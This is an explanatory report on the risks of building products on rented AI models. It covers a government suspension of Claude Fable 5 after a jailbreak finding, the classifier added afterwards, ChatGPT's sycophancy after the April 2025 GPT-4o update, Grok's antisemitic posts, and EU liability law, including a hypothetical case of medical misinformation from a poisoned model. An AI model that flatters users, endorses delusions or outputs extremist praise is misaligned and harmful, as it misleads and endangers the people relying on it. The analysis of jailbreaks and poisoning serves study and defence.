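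Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. With such a scale, both sides would have known what to test before anyone withdrew the model, although the scale alone could not have settled their factual dispute over the finding.

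### Inside the products that used Fable

Willison's (2026) blog post about Anthropic's announcement, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, includes the log of a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The 36th request got a friendly reply, but the 37th got an error message that Fable was not available, with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8. The request itself went unanswered, so a product maker's software had to make the switch to Opus 4.8 itself.

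The withdrawal was less disruptive in Anthropic's own applications. Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026), a newsletter that Anthropic does not publish, reports that new sessions moved to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8.

Companies that resell the model also stopped offering it. An AWS notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), told customers that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. APIYI's *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026) announced that this reseller was stopping because AWS had stopped. A business that bought Fable from APIYI therefore depended on both APIYI and AWS, as well as Anthropic, for access. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told developers that Vercel did not know if or when the model would return.

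GitHub (2026) suspended Fable throughout GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, and apologised for the disruption. The most detailed record comes from GitLab, a competing service. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) reports that everyone who chose Fable in the company's chat assistant got an error, and that the failed requests caused sustained errors in the services behind it. GitLab's engineers removed Fable from the product, which reduced the errors, but users still had to select another model by hand.

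Users of Cursor, a code editor, reported errors in a forum thread called *Fable 5 Model Not Available*. One had just bought a more expensive subscription to use Fable and wanted a refund. Some errors in the thread came from an earlier fault, not the order. Cursor's staff traced that fault to the format of the model's reasoning. Microsoft 365 Copilot also lost some access to Fable, according to a consultant's account in HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), but Microsoft had not confirmed a permanent removal.

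None of these companies published a figure for lost revenue or work. McCann writes that Asian and European businesses were "locked out of their AI infrastructure" for 19 days, but names none. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most product makers probably lost their best model rather than their whole service. A product that needed Fable, though, was down for 18 days. A service that promises to be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about nine hours a year, and 18 days is nearly fifty times as long.

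Anthropic restored the model on its own platforms first and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Some cloud customers had only a short wait. On 1 July, Classmethod got a response from the model through one route on AWS, while a second route returned errors and a third returned a message that the model did not exist. The same day, GitHub announced that Fable was back in GitHub Copilot, in a post that TraeAI (2026) reproduces.

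### The new classifier

The safeguard Anthropic added is a classifier that blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets such classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets past the classifier will therefore usually get help only with something in that margin, such as routine defensive security work, rather than with a real attack. Anthropic says the Amazon finding was such a case. A wider margin makes this outcome more likely but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

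Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. McCann says that CAISI confirmed the figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and praised them in general terms. Anthropic admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no rate, so a product maker cannot tell from the announcement how many of its users' requests would go to Opus 4.8.

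The sharpest reported declines come from BridgeMind, a group that tests coding models. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Fable's debugging score fell from 86.2 before the withdrawal to 25.9 after it, and its refactoring score (for reorganising existing code) fell from 73.6 to 38.4. Nobody has independently verified these results. BridgeMind blames the new safeguards for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8.

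That explanation doesn't fit the debugging score very well. If Opus 4.8 answered every blocked request, the combined score should lie between the two models' separate scores, so Opus 4.8 would have to score 25.9 or less. Anthropic reported a much smaller gap between the models on another coding test, with 80.3 percent for Fable and 69.2 percent for Opus. BridgeMind's software may have counted blocked requests as failures, but the classifier would still have had to block about 70 percent of the debugging tasks to produce the whole drop.

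A product can make the same mistake. According to Claude Marketplaces, Anthropic's API answers a blocked request with a successful response labelled as a refusal. Software that checks only for errors will miss the label and may show the user nothing useful. Anthropic offers a setting that retries the request on another model, but AI API Radar's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists it as available only on Anthropic's own API and its platform on AWS. Customers of other platforms had to add their own code to retry requests.

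### A second model and its limits

A product that can switch to a second model is also better protected against ordinary faults. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes a four-and-a-half-hour incident on 16 July, when a problem at a provider caused up to 31 percent of Fable requests in GitHub Copilot to fail. Users could avoid the failures by choosing another model or letting Copilot choose.

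If both models come from one provider, they can fail together. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a 42-minute fault on 17 June, when many Fable users were presumably relying on Opus. Anthropic gave no cause, and *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a similar fault on 6 June, before Fable's release, so the extra traffic may not have been responsible. A future order could also cover all of a provider's models. A second model from another company reduces these risks, and no provider can remotely switch off an open-weight model that runs on the product maker's own computers.

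The product maker should test the replacement model before needing it. A system prompt that engineers have spent months adjusting for one model may work badly with another, and the second model may request tools differently. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Claude Marketplaces warns that Fable's method produces about 30 percent more tokens for the same text, which can invalidate cost estimates and usage limits.

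Switching models can also change a product's security, since CAISI's tests found that some models are much easier to hijack than others. A company that switches in a hurry, as many had to on the night of Friday 12 June, may restore its service but make it easier to hijack. The company could find this out in advance by running the same hijacking tests on the second model, but it has to repeat them whenever either model changes.

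Data retention terms can also rule out a replacement model. Anthropic kept Fable's prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse, but kept none for the other Claude models in GitHub Copilot. A product maker that has promised its customers zero retention could easily switch from Fable to Opus 4.8, but not from Opus 4.8 to Fable. When Fable 5.1 arrived in September, GitHub (2026) said certain enterprise customers could get an exemption from retention.

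*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), written by lawyers for National Law Review, advises companies to find every tool that calls an affected model, including those that use an *alias*, a general name that may point to a particular model. It adds that a product maker may itself have to block foreign nationals' access to a controlled model. Even if Anthropic had kept Fable running for Americans, a company that had built it into a product might have needed to check the nationality of its own staff and users.

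Contracts can help with the cost. McCann quotes Alex Szabo, founder of TeakCharge, who advises buyers to plan a second model into the contract. The terms could let the product maker substitute another model, set a time limit for doing so and specify when customers get a refund (liability for harm is a separate matter). But no contract can oblige a provider to ignore a government order, and OpenAI's promise of six months' notice has an exception for safety and compliance. A product maker can also avoid tying what it sells to a specific model. A customer who pays for a coding assistant has less reason to demand a refund when one model disappears than a customer who paid specifically for Fable 5.

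## The faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 and users' trust

A provider can also damage a product by changing its model for the worse. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI traced the fault to the model's training, and no attacker was involved, so the case shows that a change in the core model alone can harm a product.

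Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT supported delusions and destructive ideas. A user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. According to OpenAI, it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice, where an honest answer matters more than a pleasant one.

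### How training made the model flattering

OpenAI first explained the faulty update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025) found this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one OpenAI published on 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

That longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates ChatGPT's model. OpenAI starts with a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. It then applies *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe,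 and whether users like it. The balance between these signals affects how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are reasonable to measure because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to press thumbs-up when an answer agrees with them.

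Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.9 on the main reward signal and 0.3 on users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, the total is

*R* = (1 − *w*) × (main score) + *w* × (approval score)

With *w* at 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.78 and the flattering one 0.58. With *w* at 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, so training pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the same mechanism. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

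Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that each may have contributed to sycophancy once they were combined, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs signal is a plausible but unproven cause.

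### Good test results and a bad launch

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run its standard tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the model did well. The company also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one. Those with the new model seemed to like it.

A few of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch said that this one felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because its metrics were good, despite the testers' vague objections, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

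The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the problem. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. The safety tests that could stop a launch didn't help either, because they mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might do with the model, whereas this fault put the users themselves at risk.

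OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, but it had to replace the model's weights to remove the fault. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours, so some people had used the faulty model for up to five days.

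Both accounts describe an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and Willison calls it a custom model that ChatGPT uses. Neither mentions other companies' products receiving the update. Two products that advertise GPT-4o may run on different weights, so a fault in one need not affect the other. The inheritance argument therefore applies to particular versions of a model rather than to everything sold under its name.

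OpenAI promised to block a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned to add a test for sycophancy and to let some volunteers try new versions early. These reforms are sensible, though a sycophancy test will catch only a fault that OpenAI already knows about. OpenAI also promised to take testers' unease more seriously, which may help more with unfamiliar faults.

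### Grok's offensive posts

Ten weeks later, on 8 July 2025, another chatbot's behavior changed suddenly. Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and answers users publicly on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that it sometimes made Nazi references unprompted, and that xAI paused its replies that evening.

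xAI blamed an update to the code that prepares Grok's input. The company had installed it at about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July, and it was active for 16 hours. In the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the update had put an outdated instruction into the system prompt. It led Grok to match the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

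This explanation fits the sudden start of the trouble, but Musk and xAI also pointed to the model. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's first statement, which mentioned updating the model. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote three days later that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He may have meant the general difficulty of adjusting Grok's politics rather than the cause of this incident.

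The instruction probably triggered the posts, but the model still wrote them. Given the same instruction, a model that refused more firmly to praise Hitler might not have followed the worst of it. So "independent of the underlying language model" seems too strong, even if xAI correctly identified what had changed on 7 July.

### Why users could not tell the difference

In both cases, people saw a familiar chatbot suddenly behave badly. They could see its final answers but not the weights or system prompt that produced them. They couldn't reliably tell the cause from the companies' first responses either. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to address a fault in the weights, while xAI first talked about updating the model in response to what it later called a code fault.

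An engineer with access to the model outside the product could send it the same questions with and without the product's system prompt and compare the answers. If the bad behaviour appears only with the prompt, the prompt is the likely trigger. This test works only if the API offers exactly the same weights as the product, which may not be true of a custom model like ChatGPT's. Finlayson and colleagues' method for detecting altered weights needs token scores, which a chat window doesn't show.

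Ordinary users had to rely on what the companies told them, and OpenAI told them little at first. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The user who complained on the forum asked when people would get "an actual understanding of the day-to-day difference in the model". OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations.

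Whether a fault comes from the system prompt or the model's weights matters more to a product maker than to a user, because it determines who can fix it. A product maker can correct its own system prompt in minutes. If the fault comes from the provider's change to the weights, the product maker has to go back to an earlier version, switch models or wait for the provider to fix it.

### Fixed versions and repeated tests

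A company that uses a model through an API can often choose a *fixed version*, or snapshot, which usually has a date in its name and whose weights the provider promises not to change. The company can also use an alias, a name that the provider may point to a newer version at any time. With a fixed version, an update like the one in April 2025 would not reach the company's product until the company switched to it. People who used ChatGPT's default model could not delay the update in this way.

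A model version that doesn't change also keeps its faults, including weaknesses that the provider has repaired in newer versions. It is available only until the provider retires it or a government order removes it, as happened with Claude Fable 5. The provider promises only to keep the weights the same. It may still change its filters, and a product maker can still make its own instructions worse, which is roughly what xAI says happened to Grok.

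A product maker should run the same tests on the old and new versions of a model before switching. To test for sycophancy, it could write 400 questions in which the user confidently states something false. Suppose the old version agrees with the user in 40 cases and the new one in 80. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of fewer than ten, so the new version is almost certainly more agreeable. The product maker should test the complete product, with its real system prompt and retrieval, and repeat the test after changing any of these.

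Some of the tests should be long conversations, since OpenAI admitted it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment that may seem harmless in one answer can mislead someone who receives twenty of them while planning to leave a marriage. People should also read some of the answers, as OpenAI's expert testers did.

### Whether failures cost a product its users

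Whether a failure like this reduces users' trust in a product may depend on what "trust" means. *Stated trust* is how much trust people report in surveys. *Reliance* is how far they act on the product's answers, for example by using code without checking it. *Continued use* is whether they keep using the product. A programmer can distrust an assistant and check everything it writes, but still use it every day.

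ChatGPT use did not visibly fall after the faulty update. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time, and the number kept rising through 2025. This is strong evidence against a mass departure, but new users could have offset smaller losses. The user count also doesn't measure whether the people who stayed trusted the answers less.

The best-known evidence on stated trust comes from the annual developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), while distrust rose from 31 to 46 percent (Tech Brew, 2025). In its press release, Stack Overflow (2025) said trust was "at an All Time Low", although it had asked about AI tools only since 2023.

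More developers used AI tools even as fewer said they trusted them. The share who used them rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). In the 2025 survey, the answers for daily, weekly and occasional use add up to about 79 percent.

The GPT-4o update could have contributed to the fall in trust, but Grok's posts came after the survey. ADTmag (2026) dates the 2025 survey to between 29 May and 23 June, so it began about a month after the update and ended two weeks before the posts. Ordinary errors are a more likely explanation than the update. The survey covered AI tools for programming in general, not ChatGPT specifically. In the results from Stack Overflow (2025), two thirds complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45 percent said that debugging AI-generated code took more time.

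Stack Overflow (2026) collected 30,903 responses to its 2026 survey. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that only 17.2 percent of developers don't use AI tools. Almost half of developers trust AI when they can easily check its work, but only 6.6 percent trust it for important decisions, according to Libnanews' *Developers*. Seeing the sources behind AI-generated code or technical answers is important to 78.7 percent, according to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」*.

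The rise from 33 percent to "almost half" doesn't show that trust recovered, because the 2026 figure applies only when the developer can check the answer, and the 2025 question had no such condition. The figures for use aren't exactly comparable either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow changed its question about use and stopped asking respondents whether they were developers by profession. The respondents are also volunteers, many of whom found the survey through Stack Overflow's website, so they may not represent developers in general.

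Individuals who use AI more often do tend to trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49 percent of daily users trusted AI in the 2025 survey, compared with 30 percent of weekly users. Daily users may learn when to believe the tools, or people who distrust the tools may use them less. If the second explanation is right, lost trust may reduce use without driving people away completely. A count of weekly users would miss someone who had cut back from every day to once a week.

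Evidence on reliance is thinner. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports on a Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. Of these, 96 percent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to a project. Many developers therefore rely, at least sometimes, on code they say they don't fully trust. Sonar sells code-checking software and so profits from worry about unchecked code, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

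People can also leave one product and keep using AI. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90 percent used coding agents at work every week. But @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* reports that the share using GitHub Copilot had fallen from 29 to 21 percent in a year, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had risen from 18 to 39 percent since January. The figures don't show why people switched, but they do show that a product can lose market share while the market grows, which matters more to its maker than whether people trust AI in general.

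Usefulness may explain why people put up with tools they distrust. Libnanews describes trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company randomly gave some of 4,867 developers access to GitHub Copilot. Those who used it completed an estimated 26 percent more tasks a week. A smaller experiment by METR, a research organisation, found the opposite among 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well, so the benefit depends on the work. Neither study measured trust, but developers who save time have a reason to tolerate some mistakes.

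### Security failures and ordinary errors

None of these surveys separates the effect of a security failure from that of an ordinary error. In 2025, Stack Overflow asked about accuracy and security separately in its questions on AI agents. Of nearly 29,000 respondents, 87 percent were concerned about accuracy and 81 percent about the security and privacy of data. Stack Overflow did not ask whether a particular incident had changed their minds.

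Broader surveys are even less help. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that Edelman, a public relations company, measured a three-point fall in global trust in technology companies going into 2026. But trust also fell in nearly every other kind of institution, so failures in AI products may not have caused the drop.

An experiment could separate the two effects. Participants would estimate something, such as the price of a house, then see an assistant's estimate and revise their own. Researchers could measure reliance as

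*W* = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (assistant's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses $200,000, sees an estimate of $300,000 and settles on $250,000 has a *W* of 0.5. The assistant would then make a serious mistake. The researchers would tell half the participants, chosen at random, that the model had made an error, and the other half that an attacker had tampered with it. If *W* then fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the first group and to 0.2 in the second, being told of an attack would have reduced reliance by 0.2 more than being told of an error. The researchers could then let everyone use the assistant for another month to see who came back.

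Outside a laboratory, people react only to failures they know about. Users could see ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's posts, but a victim of the EchoLeak attack on Copilot would have noticed at most a broken image. A company could therefore lose more trust over an embarrassing chatbot than over a theft of its customers' data, at least until someone disclosed the theft.

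## Who is liable when the model inside a product fails

A user who loses money because of a chatbot's wrong answer may want it back. In an early case of this kind, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for what the chatbot on its website had told a customer.

### The Air Canada ruling

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that the site's chatbot offered a reduced bereavement fare even to people who had already travelled, if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare six days later. The airline refused because its policy, explained on a page the chatbot's answer had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

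Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of them. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the full and reduced fares, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

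The ruling is a weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Moffatt had no lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a comment on a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) calls the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow. The chatbot gave an ordinary wrong answer, and no attacker was involved. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so Rivers made no finding on whether it used a language model. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the technology may have been much simpler. Nobody asked whether a supplier should share the cost.

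Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its model thoroughly could argue that it had taken such care, particularly if the fault came from a kind of poisoning that standard tests miss. That argument is no longer a defense under European law for some kinds of harm.

### What the AI Act requires of each company

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets regulators fine them, but it doesn't give an injured user a right to compensation. It sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which are in effect foundation models, and for the finished systems companies build with them. Four of its articles matter most for the security of a core model.

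| Article | Who has the duty | What the company must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Give product makers documentation on the model's abilities and limits | Since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
| 55 | Providers of the most capable models | Test the model against adversaries, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it | Since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
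| 15 | Makers of high-risk products | Make the product accurate, robust and secure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 25 | Companies in the supply chain of a high-risk product | Agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 15 is unusually specific about attacks, naming data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. But it covers only high-risk systems. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* lists as high-risk uses such as employment, education and essential services, and products such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. An assistant that summarises office email would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not have applied to most of the attacks on Copilot.

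Article 25 addresses a problem for product makers, who answer for the whole system but can't inspect a rented model. It also makes a company take on the full duties for a high-risk system if the company puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. A business that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for screening job applicants therefore can't leave those duties to the chatbot's provider.

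An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 changed the dates in the table by postponing the high-risk duties (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to Mondaq, standalone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The amendment did not postpone the duties on model providers, so they must still document their models for product makers. The maker of a high-risk product, however, doesn't yet have to meet Article 15's standard for resisting an attack.

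### Liability for a defective product

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that day.

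The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. Its preamble explains that this includes software that runs in the cloud, and that companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. A *component* can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to work. A rented model appears to fit this definition well. If a defective component makes the product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the product's manufacturer or the component's, but can't collect it twice.

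A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements, and according to the preamble, a security vulnerability can itself make a product defective. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the victim by showing that a hacker also contributed to the harm. It also can't rely on a notice that the product's answers may be wrong, because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. If the manufacturer still controls the software, it remains liable for defects that a later update introduces. If an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 injured someone, the provider couldn't defend itself by saying that the model was safe at launch.

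The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, as well as purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination. It therefore wouldn't cover Moffatt's fare or an email stolen through EchoLeak, though data protection law might help the email's owner. Companies can't claim under the directive, so a business that lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days would have to rely on its contract.

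National law still governs these other losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. That is a reasonable argument against more rules on how companies build AI, but it doesn't address how people who have lost money can recover it.

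### How the directive makes proof easier

The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Few people could do this if they had to explain a model's weights to a judge. The directive therefore lets a court order the company to hand over relevant evidence once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

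The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The European Union says that machine learning can cause such difficulty and that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

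Article 15 of the AI Act, which has been delayed, requires high-risk products to have protection against poisoning. Once it applies, a claimant who shows that a product lacked this protection could benefit from the presumption that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules. Until then, the claimant has to find another mandatory rule, such as one in medical device law, or prove the defect some other way.

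### Which countries have adopted it

The directive doesn't apply directly, so each country has to write it into national law (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Many were late. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that three of the 27 member states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany followed on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that it had not published a draft.

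The national versions also differ. The directive has a *development risk defence*, which protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Germany keeps this defence, but Finland's draft omits it. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficult cases, which helps claimants. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, and the courts may have to decide.

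Italy has gone further with a decree that took effect on 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq, it gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a presumption of causation and the right to sue the company's liability insurer directly.

The directive does not apply in the United Kingdom except in Northern Ireland, which must adopt it under the UK's post-Brexit agreement with the EU. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed similar treatment of software and AI in October 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the Commission's final report, so any new British law is some way off.

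### What a contract can change

When a product maker rents a model, it agrees to the provider's terms, and two kinds of clause in them matter most if something goes wrong. A *liability cap* limits how much one company can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. An *indemnity* is one company's promise to cover certain claims against the other, so an indemnity for copyright claims would not help a product maker whose user had been injured.

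Neither clause can reduce an injured person's rights under the directive. But the directive bars contractual limits only "in relation to the injured person" and leaves national law to settle how the companies divide the compensation. A provider could therefore be fully liable to the injured person but owe its own customer very little. The directive's one special rule on this point prevents a product maker from recovering from a small supplier of defective software if the maker gave up that right in the contract. The large model providers are too big to benefit from this rule. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany left it out as unnecessary because ordinary contract law already deals with such agreements.

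Under the EU's product liability directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand in the EU will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses someone's money. Contracts therefore have more influence over who bears financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer.

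Reed Smith advises companies to check what their contracts say about indemnities, security updates and access to information. A product maker with no right to see the model provider's records may struggle to defend itself, even if the fault was entirely in the model.

### A poisoned health application

Suppose a German company launches a health application in February 2027 on a model rented from an American provider. Someone has planted false articles about medicines in the model's training data, a method that has worked in experiments. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can also take ibuprofen, and the application tells her that the combination is safe, although it raises the risk of bleeding. She takes both, bleeds internally and can't work for months. Her losses come to the equivalent of $200,000.

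She could sue the German company as the manufacturer of the application and the American provider as the manufacturer of a component. Because the provider is outside the EU, she could also sue its EU importer or authorised representative. She could sue the attacker under ordinary law, but would first have to find them.

Her claim against the German company is simpler. She has to prove only that the application was less safe than people are entitled to expect, not that anyone poisoned the model. She needs evidence of the answer she received, such as a screenshot like Moffatt's or the company's stored record of the conversation. Bleeding is typical of this combination of drugs, so once she has shown the defect, the court may presume that it caused her injury. The company might reply that she ignored a clear instruction to ask a pharmacist. If the court agrees that she was partly at fault, it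 can reduce her compensation.

To win against the provider, the claimant has to show that the model was defective and made the application defective. Her experts could check this by asking the model the same question outside the application, but only the provider can show what was in the training data. German law lets the court order a supplier to disclose evidence even if she hasn't sued it. However, A&O Shearman points out that such a supplier may withhold trade secrets and that its failure to disclose evidence doesn't create a presumption of defect. She therefore has good reason to sue both companies.

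Both companies could argue that the directive doesn't cover the answer, because its preamble says that information is not a product and gives e-books and media files as examples. On this view, a false sentence from a chatbot is like one in a medical handbook. The patient would reply that software generated the answer to her question, and that the preamble holds manufacturers responsible when a product they designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour causes harm. Her argument seems stronger, because nobody wrote or checked the answer before she read it, but the courts have yet to decide the question under the new directive.

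The provider could also blame the application's design, because the maker of a component isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the product around it. It might argue that it sold a general-purpose model, and that a health company should have checked every answer about medicines against a database. The missing check might make the application defective, but the false information was in the model before the German company rented it. A court could reasonably find both companies liable.

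The development risk defence will probably cause the most argument. The provider could point out that poisoned models have passed standard medical tests. The patient could answer that, in an experiment, a screening program had already caught most of such a model's harmful answers, so the defect was discoverable. The legal test is whether the science and technology of the time made it possible to discover the defect, not whether this provider knew about it. It is unclear how a court would apply that test to a fault that anyone could have found by asking about the right two drugs but nobody had a particular reason to look for.

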